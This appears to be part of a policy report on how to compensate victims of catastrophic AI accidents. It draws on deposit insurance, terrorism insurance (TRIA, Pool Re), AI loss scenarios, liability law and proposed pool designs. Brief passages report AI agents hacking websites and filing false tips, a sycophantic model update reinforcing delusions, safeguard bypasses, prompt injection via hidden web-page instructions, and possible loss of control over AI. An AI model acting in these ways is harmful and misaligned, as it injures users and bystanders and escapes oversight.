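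Charging riskier banks more seems to reduce moral hazard, and 55 countries were doing so by 2016. But George Pennacchi has shown that a premium equal to a bank's expected loss can encourage correlated losses. Suppose Bank A and Bank B each have a 1% chance per year of failing, and either failure would cost the fund $1 billion. Bank A's failure would be unrelated to the rest of the economy, while Bank B would fail only in a deep recession, along with many other banks. Both would pay a premium of $10 million, although the fund would find it much harder to cover Bank B's failure. Investments that collapse in recessions usually offer higher returns to compensate, so banks charged this way have a reason to buy them.

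The banking studies apply only partly to accident pools because, unlike depositors, people who live near a dangerous plant have no money to withdraw from it. The company's lenders and investors are more like depositors, and they may stop asking about safety if they expect the state to rescue the company too.

Deposit insurance can also prevent some of the losses it covers, because depositors who believe in the guarantee have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. An accident pool lacks this benefit, since public confidence in a compensation fund does not make a reactor less likely to melt down.

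### Insurers that other insurers protect

American states have guaranty funds that pay the customers of failed insurers, mostly by charging the surviving insurers after a failure. States adopted these funds at different times between 1969 and 1982. *Guaranty funds and risk-taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997) compares the investments of property and liability insurers before and after each law.

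Insurers moved into riskier assets after guaranty fund laws passed, but the change was statistically significant only for stock insurers, which belong to shareholders. Shareholders keep the profit if risky investments succeed, while the guaranty fund pays most of the claims if losses bankrupt the insurer. Managers of a mutual, which belongs to its policyholders, have less reason to take such risks because there is no separate group of shareholders to profit from them.

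This is encouraging but indirect evidence for having dangerous companies insure each other through an industry mutual. Lee and colleagues studied how insurers invest their money, whereas the concern for an accident pool is how its members run their plants. A company that belongs to an industry mutual still has its own shareholders, who would keep the profits from cutting corners on safety.

Comparing states that passed laws at different times is better than comparing 61 very different countries, because a general shift toward shares among insurers would not have followed the dates of the laws. However, most states acted within a few years of 1969, which limits the variation in dates. A large insurer also has no single date of adoption, because it operates in many states but has one investment portfolio.

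An insurer can also exploit a guaranty fund by selling too many policies too cheaply. It collects the premiums, and if it fails before the claims arrive, other insurers pay the claims. Bohn and Hall (1997), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, found that more than a third of failed insurers had increased their premium income by over 50% in the two years before they failed. The growth was faster in types of insurance where claims take years to arrive, as one would expect if insurers were exploiting that delay. States with better-resourced regulators had less of this rapid growth.

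Rapid growth can also bankrupt an honest insurer that misjudges its prices, so the figure doesn't prove intent. But the pattern should worry anyone designing a pool for slow harms such as asbestos disease, because a company could collect years of profits before the first claim.

### Disaster aid and flood insurance

Carolyn Kousky, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky (2018) asked whether American households buy less flood insurance when the federal government gives them disaster aid. This is hard to answer because aid follows floods, and floods themselves lead people to buy insurance. A simple comparison could therefore hide any drop in purchases that the aid causes.

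Research has found that disaster grants reduced the amount of flood insurance people bought afterwards, but not the share of households with a policy. The law may partly explain this, since homeowners in flood zones who accept a grant generally have to buy flood insurance to remain eligible for more aid, but can choose a smaller policy.

A typical grant is a few thousand dollars, while a federal flood policy can cover a house for up to $250,000. People who rely on a grant instead of a policy are therefore making a bad bargain, and they probably overestimate how much help they will get. An implicit guarantee can change behaviour even if the government would never pay most of what people expect.

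### Terrorism insurance after 11 September

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers then excluded terrorism from most new contracts, and within months most states allowed insurers to exclude it from commercial policies too.

After terrorism insurance collapsed, the Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group that was lobbying for a federal backstop, counted about $15 billion of building projects that had stalled or been cancelled for lack of cover. That was less than 2% of the roughly $850 billion Americans spent on construction in 2002, and some of the projects might have stalled anyway because of the 2001 recession. Trout and colleagues go too far when they write that the collapse "froze construction and grounded aviation".

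The authorities grounded flights immediately after the attacks for security reasons. Later that month, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they would cancel most of their liability cover for war and terrorism. No law required governments in the United States and Europe to step in, but they could hardly let an entire industry stop. They quickly provided replacement cover, and the airlines kept flying.

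### The American terrorism programme

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002 as a temporary measure for three years, and has renewed it four times. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to business customers, who may decline it. The government collects no premium beforehand. Its current terms are:

- The government pays nothing unless insured losses from attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism exceed $200 million in a year. This is the trigger.
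- Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance that the law covers.
- Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of claims and the insurer pays 20%.
- Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more.
- The Treasury can recover its payments later through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, and for smaller losses it has to.

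Suppose an attack causes $1.2 billion of claims, all against one insurer that collected $1 billion in premiums the year before. The insurer pays a $200 million deductible. The government pays 80% of the remaining $1 billion, or $800 million, and the insurer pays the other $200 million. The Treasury then has to collect 140% of its payment, or $1.12 billion, from businesses across the country that buy insurance.

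A much larger attack would have a quite different result. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that causes more than $240 billion of losses. Suppose that insurance covered all of this and that insurers' deductibles came to $50 billion. (In reality, many policies exclude nuclear contamination, so victims could be worse off than the table suggests.)

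| | $1.2 billion attack | $240 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | $0.2 billion | $50 billion |
| Insurers' 20% share | $0.2 billion | $10 billion |
| Federal payment | $0.8 billion | $40 billion |
| Claims above the annual cap | None | $140 billion |
| Compulsory recoupment | $1.12 billion | None |

The Treasury must recover money only until the industry has borne a set amount, roughly equal to the average of all insurers' deductibles over the previous three years. In the larger attack, insurers have already paid more than that, so the Treasury can choose whether to recover its $40 billion. The government would therefore make a profit, before interest, after a moderate attack, but might never get its money back after a catastrophic one. Congress would also have to decide whether to help with the $140 billion above the cap.

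The surcharge is a flat percentage of premiums. A shop owner in Nebraska pays the same rate as the owner of a Manhattan skyscraper, so the surcharge gives nobody a reason to reduce the risk.

#### Did private insurers come back?

Private terrorism cover did return. Among large American clients of the insurance broker Marsh, the share that bought it rose from 27% in 2003 to 58% in 2005, then stayed at around 60% for years. The cover usually costs only a few per cent of a company's property premium.

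Congress also gave insurers a larger share of the risk by raising the deductible from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20% in 2007, and later cutting the federal share of losses above it from an initial 90% to 80%. Take-up did not fall, which is probably the best evidence that a government can start with a generous backstop and withdraw part of it as private insurers gain confidence.

It is much harder to say how much of the recovery the backstop caused. The law covered all American insurers at once, so there is no uncovered group to compare them with. Insurers had raised new capital after 2001, and no attack on a similar scale followed, so prices would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Carpenter and colleagues, who want a similar programme for AI, note that the Congressional Research Service in 2019 and the Treasury in 2024 both credited the programme with strengthening the private market,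 though the Treasury runs the programme and so was partly judging its own work.

Stock prices give more reason for scepticism. Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins, Christopher Lewis and Ran Wei (2004) studied how share prices reacted as the law moved through Congress. If the backstop had solved a serious problem for property companies, banks and airlines, their shares should have risen, but the reaction was mostly negative. They suggest that a law with set limits may have lowered investors' hopes of a larger, improvised bailout. However, share prices respond to many things, and investors may have guessed the outcome before the key votes.

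There is also some evidence of moral hazard. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011) found that American insurers spread their terrorism risk less widely than their ordinary property risk, which the government does not share. They called the finding preliminary. It concerns how insurers choose their customers and does not show that anyone guarded a building less carefully. The operator of a dangerous technology has far more control over whether an accident happens than a building's owner has over terrorist attacks, so a backstop for accidents could do more harm to safety than the terrorism programme has done.

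The programme also produces information. The Treasury has asked insurers for data every year since 2016, and responding has been compulsory for all but small insurers since 2017. As part of this, insurers estimate their losses from an imagined attack. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. According to Carpenter and colleagues, at least 90% of relevant insurers respond, and the whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. The responses show how a given loss would be divided between insurers and the government, but not how likely that loss is.

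The US terrorism risk insurance programme ends on 31 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. Uncertainty about renewal could affect the market before then, since a one-year policy sold in mid-2027 would run into 2028. Congress let the programme lapse at the end of 2014 and revived it 12 days later, without serious disruption. That lapse is weak evidence of what a permanent end would do, because insurers expected Congress to act.

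### Britain's Pool Re

Britain had faced the same problem a decade earlier. After the Irish Republican Army bombed the City of London in April 1992, reinsurers stopped covering British commercial property against terrorism. In 1993 the government and the insurance industry set up Pool Re, an industry mutual that reinsures its members against terrorism.

Pool Re collects premiums in advance and has built up a fund of about £7 billion. If a loss exhausts the fund, the Treasury lends Pool Re whatever it needs to pay claims, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. Pool Re pays for this guarantee every year, and since 2015 the charge has been around half of its premiums. Unlike American taxpayers, British taxpayers are therefore paid for bearing the risk in years without large losses.

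The fee for the guarantee may not be right, because it depends on how much Pool Re collects and nobody knows the expected cost of an attack large enough to empty the fund. But Pool Re is a working example of a prefunded pool with an explicit guarantee that the industry pays for. Few of the schemes for other disasters work this way.

Neither country's programme has faced a loss near its limits. The American programme has never paid a claim. Pool Re has paid a little over £600 million since 1993, less than a tenth of its present fund, and has never needed the Treasury's money. If an attack cost it £20 billion, it would have to borrow about £13 billion. Repaying that from its recent premium income of roughly £300 million a year would take more than 40 years, even if the loan were interest-free and every premium went towards it.

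## How large AI claims could be and what cover exists

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so estimates of very large AI losses come from scenarios, which draw heavily on research on ordinary cyberattacks. Terrorism insurers, by contrast, can use past bombings to estimate what the next one might cost.

In one of the largest estimates, a July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Most of that loss would come from people's reactions, as insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI, regulators clamped down and investors pulled out. The lead author works for an AI insurer, which benefits if people believe that a lack of insurance would make a disaster much worse.

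### Where the trillions come from

Trout and colleagues reason by analogy with two cyberattack scenarios and the September 2001 attacks. They do not model an AI accident, and they leave detailed AI scenarios to future research.

*Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) describes the first scenario, in which an insider plants faulty code in an update to database software that has half the world market. For 15 months the software quietly corrupts its customers' data, including their backups, and businesses lose trust in computers generally. The damage reduces world output over five years by $4.5 trillion in the standard version and $15 trillion in the most extreme one, equal to 8% and 26% of one year's output. The same percentages of a $30 trillion American economy would be $2.4 trillion and $7.8 trillion, so "several trillion" is consistent with this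 scenario.

Ruffle and colleagues reached their totals, which run to trillions, by feeding assumed shocks to productivity, confidence and consumption into a model of the world economy. The totals therefore depend on how badly businesses would lose confidence, and they don't follow from any particular amount of direct damage. The researchers call the scenario a stress test, not a prediction, and put its chance at roughly 1 in 100 a year, based on experts' judgement.

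The second scenario, *Business blackout* (2015) from the insurance market Lloyd's, gives smaller numbers. Hackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people lose power. This costs the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Adjusted for growth since 2015, the main version would cost about $400 billion today.

Of the three, only the attacks of September 2001 actually happened. Trout and colleagues estimate, in 2026 dollars, that the deaths cost $14 billion and the destroyed property $42 billion, and that the total including lost output was about $150 billion. That total is 2.7 times the direct damage. At the same ratio, an accident with $100 billion of direct damage would cost about $270 billion, less than a tenth of $3 trillion.

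An accident could cause a loss of several trillion dollars if it destroyed trust in a technology that the whole economy depends on. That figure is probably much too high as a forecast for a typical $100 billion accident.

### Why most lost output is not a claim

Lost output is also a poor guide to what a pool would have to pay. The owner of a warehouse destroyed by fire may have a claim for the building, but the loss of the building does not itself reduce GDP, which measures production. GDP does fall when nervous companies across the country postpone investment, but those companies usually have nobody to sue.

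American courts generally reject claims by people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. A café that loses customers because an accident closed the offices next door usually gets nothing. Some statutes make exceptions, such as oil spill laws that let fishermen claim for lost income.

In the blackout scenario, Lloyd's estimated insured losses of $21.4 billion, about 9% of the economic cost, rising to $71.1 billion in the most extreme version. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) describes another Lloyd's scenario, in which an attack on a payments system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Lloyd's expected insurance to cover only a small part of such a loss. Cyber insurers had collected about $9.2 billion in premiums in 2022.

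Insured losses differ from valid claims against a developer because they include claims that businesses make on their own policies and leave out the losses of uninsured victims who could sue.

A pool can look closer to adequate just because the law recognises fewer claims. Suppose an AI accident causes $100 billion of direct damage, and courts hold the developer liable for $40 billion of it. The $15 billion pool from the first section would fall $25 billion short of the accepted claims, but victims would still go without $85 billion, including the $60 billion the courts rejected.

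### What incidents have cost so far

The AI incidents of 2026 are much smaller than any of these scenarios. The Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times mentions agents that hacked into websites, an agent that submitted false tips about unsolved murders, and chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicides and killings, but gives no cost for any of them. Trout and colleagues suggest that the new wrongful-death lawsuits could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. At $10 million each, it would take 10,000 settlements to reach $100 billion.

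| Event or scenario | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| One wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot | Millions to tens of millions | A possible settlement |
| A solar company's lawsuit over Google's AI search | Tens of millions | Contracts the company says it lost |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | An agreed payment |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (faulty security software, not AI) | Tens of billions | Rough estimate of American losses |
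| Attack on the American power grid (scenario) | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | Total economic impact |
| Corrupted database software (scenario) | $4.5 trillion to $15 trillion | World output lost over five years |

The largest AI payment in the table came from a copyright dispute, not an accident. The CrowdStrike outage is a better guide to the damage a faulty update can do when many businesses depend on one supplier. It cost far more than any single AI incident in the table, but probably less than $100 billion.

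Incident counts don't help much in estimating losses. Trout and colleagues built an index of AI incidents that roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of AI use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. They warn that the data are noisy, cover a short period, and combine very different events.

Even a perfect count of incidents would not measure the size of the losses. If 999 incidents cost $10,000 each and one costs $10 billion, the average loss is about $10 million, but only $10,000 without the largest incident. In this example, a database that had not yet recorded its first catastrophe would understate the expected loss per incident by a factor of about a thousand.

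Another problem is that many incidents never lead to a claim, and some of the most expensive claims do not come from what people would usually call an incident. RAND found that misinformation dominates recorded AI incidents, while copyright and similar disputes dominate lawsuits.

New AI capabilities can also make past losses a poor guide to future ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Trout and colleagues, Mozilla, using Mythos, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An attacker with a similar model could have exploited those flaws.

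### Cover on sale in late 2026

Insurers sell very little cover written specifically for AI. Specialist policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS. Munich Re's limit is $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, which would pay 0.3% of $100 billion in claims.

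George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in saying so. Still, the head of insurance broking at Marsh, which earns its money by placing policies with insurers that have capacity, also sees too little of it.

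Insurers have the money to offer more cover than they do. Trout earlier estimated that they could together cover about $20 billion for one company, 400 times Munich Re's limit. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could manage catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, but would offer almost no cover for losses above $50 billion. They also think that by 2030 insurers could offer policies worth billions to businesses using AI agents, if insurers share data and agree on standards.

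Below about $20 billion, the main obstacle seems to be that insurers do not know how to price the risk. CSIS cites an assessment that generative AI does not meet three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable. Insurers cannot establish the largest possible loss or how often losses occur, and their customers know much more than they do about how the customers use AI.

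The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered by ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, which the insurance industry calls silent cover. Insurers mostly set the premiums for these policies without considering AI, so a large AI accident could bring claims that no insurer had planned for.

Insurers are preparing to remove this cover. In 2026 more than 60 American insurers applied to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year and is considering others for AI agents.

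Insurers that are permitted to exclude AI will not necessarily do so, however. AIG, one of the insurers with that option, said it adopts Verisk's forms automatically. Marsh has told insurers that exclusions would be a backward step and that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if insurers impose them. Some insurers are adding AI cover instead. CFC, for example, added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026.

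If exclusions for AI harms spread, ordinary insurance policies will no longer provide the first layer of cover. A pool designed to pay only after those policies would either receive many small claims or leave victims with small losses to collect from the company responsible.

Much of the evidence about this market comes from companies that do business in it. Aon supplied the figure for silent cover, and three of its employees are among Trout's co-authors. Another co-author, Rune Kvist, is a founder of Trout's employer, and the Wall Street Journal quotes him on gaps in developers' insurance. Specialist AI insurers supplied the newspaper's estimate that the biggest AI companies are accumulating liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The small limits are easy to check against the policies on sale, but the estimates of how much cover developers need are much less certain.

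### What developers say about their own insurance

In a warning to prospective shareholders, Anthropic expresses doubt about insurers' expertise and capacity, according to the National Law Review. It also says its existing insurance may not cover all the liabilities that could arise from misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. Anthropic may be unable to buy cover for some of these liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all.

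A pool can add capacity by collecting money from developers and borrowing the rest, but this doesn't solve the lack of expertise in pricing AI risks. Whoever sets the developers' contributions has to estimate the same risks that insurers find hard to price.

A developer can also use its own money. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its balance sheet and, according to CSIS, was reportedly considering using investors' funds for future settlements. This may work for lawsuits of a few billion dollars, especially while investors are keen to provide more money.

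A developer's own money is a less reliable source of compensation for a catastrophe than for smaller claims. The money is not reserved for victims, so managers can spend it on computers, and if the company fails, victims have to share it with other creditors. Investors are also unlikely to put new money into a developer that has just caused a disaster. A pool or a separate trust would reserve the money for victims, but the developer would have to give up control of it.

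### One model behind many claims

AI losses are likely to be correlated because thousands of businesses use the same few models. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, and the new version sometimes reinforced users' delusions. OpenAI reversed the update a week later. The consequences were limited, but a more dangerous change could reach just as many people before anyone noticed.

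Some weaknesses affect more than one developer. Researchers have demonstrated ways to bypass the safeguards of many different models, and have shown that instructions can spread from one AI agent to another. Three companies provide about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, so a failure at one of them could disrupt agents built on several developers' models. Agents can also trigger one another's actions, much as automated trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to each other.

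RAND identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different types of insurance. In the blackout scenario, a single event leads to claims in more than 30 types of insurance. An insurer that keeps its cyber policies small may still face property and liability claims from the same event.

Companies have some protection because many that build AI products keep a second developer's model ready as a backup, and developers can correct a fault quickly. Backups work well when a model stops responding, because everyone notices, but they are much less useful when a model gives plausible but wrong answers for months, like the corrupted database in the Sybil scenario.

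Insurers can protect themselves more simply by excluding losses that begin with a failure of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. The policyholder, or the people it harmed, would then have to seek the money from the model's developer. A pool that protects the developers' victims could therefore end up with the correlated losses that insurers were least willing to cover.

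AI developers in a compensation pool could still pay a levy if a defect affected only one competitor's model, but they probably could not if it affected every large model.

### When a developer would be liable

A pool pays only valid claims, and it is often unclear when an AI developer owes victims anything. EconoFact notes in *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) that the growing number of AI lawsuits raises complicated questions about who is responsible.

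An AI developer's liability could depend on whether courts treat a model as a product or a service. American manufacturers can be strictly liable for defective products, whereas a person harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. AI developers have few settled practices that a court could use to judge negligence. Trout and colleagues expect courts to define reasonable care case by case, probably by referring to a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. They doubt that passing an audit would be enough to win a case.

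Developers may also have less protection than earlier internet companies did. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks the law may protect AI companies less, because their models help create the content.

Misuse also makes it harder to establish who is liable. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Victims may have a strong claim against the criminal but no realistic way to collect. Their claim against the developer could depend on whether it should have foreseen the attack and made the model refuse to help.

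Contracts settle some disputes in advance, usually in the developer's favour. CSIS notes that suppliers cap their liability to business customers, leaving more of the risk with those customers and ultimately with consumers. The cap does not normally bind a stranger injured by the AI, because that person has not signed the contract.

Compensation is even harder to settle when harm spans several countries. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that researchers have studied how to prevent AI harms much more than who should pay for them, including when the damage crosses borders. A victim may need a judgment against a company in another country, and the *Prestige* case shows how long courts can disagree about whether to enforce one.

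The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence judges, has a project to clarify the rules on civil liability for AI. The project's reporter is Mark Geistfeld, who wrote *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026).

Until the law settles, anyone sizing a pool faces a very wide range of possible payouts. After a $100 billion accident, the pool would pay nothing if a court found no duty of care, but it might owe nearly every claim for injury and property damage if the court applied strict liability. One appeal ruling could also increase claims against every developer at once. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in liability law helped bring parts of the American insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

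### Which harms a pool could pay for

A pool can help after an AI accident only if someone identifies the cause and there are victims who can receive the money. The size of the accident also matters.

| Type of harm | Example | Could a pool pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage | An AI agent deletes a company's database | Yes, but insurers or the company responsible can usually pay |
| Mass damage | One faulty model disrupts thousands of hospitals | Yes, up to the money the pool can raise |
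| No identifiable cause or defendant | An epidemic that may have started with AI-assisted research | Only if the law relaxes the usual proof |
| Nobody left to compensate | Human extinction | No |

A compensation pool is poorly suited to ordinary damage. American consumers filed about 800 AI lawsuits in 2025, and a pool that handled every such dispute would spend much of its time and money on administration. It could avoid this by paying only for losses above a threshold, as California's wildfire fund does.

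A pool would be most useful when an identifiable model causes mass damage. The shortfall also matters most in that case, because there may be far more valid claims than the pool can pay.

A pool would have much more trouble with harm whose cause nobody can prove. Suppose an attacker releases a virus and investigators suspect that AI helped design it. The attacker may have used several models, or a freely downloadable one whose developer has no record of its use. Even an accident inside one company can be hard to trace. Trout and colleagues point out that a hidden instruction on someone else's web page can divert an AI agent, and the page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

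If a legislature let a pool pay claims without proof against a particular developer, it would have to decide how much of a loss to attribute to AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone. If another pandemic caused $10 trillion in such losses and the law attributed 1% of them to AI, the claims would total $100 billion. Misinformation raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, since it can harm many people slightly without causing any of them a loss they could prove.

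Some researchers also warn that people could lose control of advanced AI systems and that this could lead to human extinction, which no fund could compensate for. Even in a disaster that left survivors, a pool's bonds might be worthless because the government that issued them had collapsed.

If nobody could collect damages after an accident, liability gives a developer no extra reason to prevent it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, therefore wants courts to award larger punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. Developers would then pay for some of the risk of catastrophe while courts can still collect. But this requires a smaller accident to happen first, and a judge or jury would have to estimate how close it came to being much worse.

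## Designs proposed for an AI compensation pool

Researchers and insurers have proposed several ways to pay the victims of an AI accident that bankrupts the developer responsible. Most borrow from the way the nuclear power industry covers accidents. They differ mainly on who should bear the losses that private insurers will not cover, and whether anyone should pay for that protection in advance.

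| Design | Who pays before an accident | Who pays after it | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | Its insurers, up to the cap | Sets the cap and charges nothing |
| Three layers of insurance | Developers, through premiums and a pool | Insurers, then the pool, then the state | Reinsures extreme losses |
| Federal indemnity | The developer, through a fee for each training run | The state | Charges a fee based on expert surveys |
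| Developers' mutual | Members, through premiums and capital | The mutual | Nothing, unless it reinsures the mutual |
| Shared residual liability | Nobody | The responsible developer, then its competitors | Enforces the debt and charges nothing |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, who deposit money in return for interest | The deposit | Nothing |

### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to carry insurance against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or the involvement of a biological weapon or critical infrastructure. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap set by law.

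A liability cap usually makes companies less careful, but Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. A cap set well above the company's assets, with compulsory insurance to match, puts more money at stake than unlimited liability would. He suggests that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make AI companies do less without making them more careful. The argument works for a start-up but is weaker for Alphabet or Microsoft, whose net assets may exceed $200 billion.

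Trout also expects the developers that most underestimate the danger to be the most successful. A premium helps because even a developer that dismisses the risk has to pay it every year. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* adds that an insurer has to pay if it misjudges a developer, whereas an auditor hired by the developer has no comparable stake.

The main problem is that nobody sells this much insurance. Trout later estimated that commercial insurers could cover about $20 billion for one company, a tenth of the $200 billion cap. A legislature could limit the requirement to what insurers sell, which would leave most of the losses from a catastrophe uninsured, or it could have the government cover the rest. It would also have to stop developers from meeting the requirement by buying coverage from insurers they set up themselves.

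The Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test a model in simulations before covering it, so regulators and investors can take even a policy far smaller than the possible loss as a sign that an outsider has examined the risk.

Making the developer exclusively liable is more debatable for AI than for reactors. A hospital that connects an AI agent to its equipment has some control over what the agent can damage. Trout replies that customers are less able to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and developers know more about them than customers do. Exclusive liability also removes the need to pay for overlapping insurance policies. But the hospital would have less reason to be careful if patients could sue only the developer.

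### Federal reinsurance for the top layer

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes federal reinsurance for extreme losses. Developers would have to buy private insurance, and an industry-run pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe.

Under that division, the pool covers the losses that ordinary insurers handle best, and the state covers those that are hardest to price. With the tail index of 1.2 used earlier, about half of expected losses lie above the first $15 billion, so the fee for the federal layer would matter at least as much as the pool's design.

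Trout and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement in which the government could demand premiums, security measures and disclosure in return for its backstop. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce. They cite Price-Anderson as a precedent. Britain's Pool Re is a closer precedent because it pays the Treasury for a guarantee, while large reactors no longer have a guaranteed federal layer under Price-Anderson.

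### A federal indemnity priced by experts

In a companion paper from 2024, Trout removes insurers from the top layer. The federal government would cover disasters that private insurers cannot, and developers would have to pay a fee for each large training run. A government agency would estimate what various disasters would cost, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely they are.

The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their own models but would pay more if the reported risk were high. Trout would reward honest answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for questions whose true answers nobody can check.

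#### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether a model trained with a given amount of computing has more than a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster within five years.

1. Each expert answers yes or no.
2. Each also predicts what share of the experts will give each answer.
3. The agency calculates the actual share for each answer, x, and the geometric mean of the predicted shares, y. (The geometric mean of 100 numbers is the 100th root of their product.)
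4. An expert's answer scores ln(x/y), which is positive if the answer is more common than the experts predicted.
5. An expert's prediction scores the sum, over both answers, of x × ln(p/x), where p is the share that expert predicted. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less.
6. The agency pays experts according to their total scores.

Suppose 40 of 100 experts say yes, and each of them predicted that half would. The other 60 say no, and each predicted that a fifth would say yes.

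| | Experts who say yes | Experts who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Average predicted share | 29% | 66% |
| Score for the answer | +0.33 | −0.10 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.31 | −0.20 |

The experts who said yes scored higher despite being in the minority, so the method does not simply reward the majority. It relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes expects half the group to agree, but knows that the doubters predicted a much smaller share. If she is right, yes scores about +0.46 and no scores about −0.24, so she expects a higher score for answering honestly. A doubter who expects 80% of the group to say no would expect +0.09 for an honest answer and −0.18 for a false one.

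An expert has an incentive to be honest only if they think enough of the others will be honest too. Trout would therefore recruit mostly independent experts, fine anyone who colludes and reward whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from surveying the experts just beforehand, because they could use the results to manipulate the scores.

Scoring alone may not make developers answer honestly, since a lower fee could be worth far more to them than a good score. The agency could pay enormous rewards for good scores, or it could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. Trout notes that the second option lets a developer raise its competitors' fees by reporting high risks. This may tempt the developer to exaggerate those risks.

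#### What the fee would achieve

Earlier calculations showed that a fee that is far too low overall can still encourage care if it falls when a company becomes safer. Trout's sample survey question covers only the amount of computing, so a fee based on it would encourage smaller training runs rather than more careful ones. To reward safety, the survey would have to cover each developer separately, but most independent experts would know little about a developer's internal precautions.

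Honest experts can also be wrong. If they put the yearly chance of an $85 billion shortfall at 0.1%, the fair fee is $85 million a year, but at 5% it is $4.25 billion. The scoring method does not show which estimate is closer to the truth. Trout says the available studies fit the theory but the method needs more testing.

He would spend the fees on safety research, with the government adding more to projects that several developers support. Under the matching formula he recommends, a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If a single developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula encourages developers to share the cost of research that benefits all of them.

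Money spent on research is not available to victims, so Trout's scheme is a tax on risk combined with a federal promise to pay. That promise depends on the government's ability to borrow after an accident.

### A mutual owned by the developers

AI developers could instead insure one another through a mutual. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to govern advanced AI, and that most lawsuits end in settlements without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would have its members' money at stake, so it would enforce standards, review incidents and share the cost of safety research. All three authors work for an AI insurer that might do business with such a mutual.

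Even a few members can save a lot of capital if their accidents are independent. If six developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion loss, they need $120 billion to meet the 99.5% target separately but only $20 billion together. A flaw common to all their models would remove the saving.

Supporters of an AI mutual cite NEIL, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, but it mainly insures owners against damage to their own plants. An AI mutual would have to pay people outside its membership. Shipping mutuals do this, though the one that insured the tanker *Prestige* spent years resisting claims above the shipowner's liability cap.

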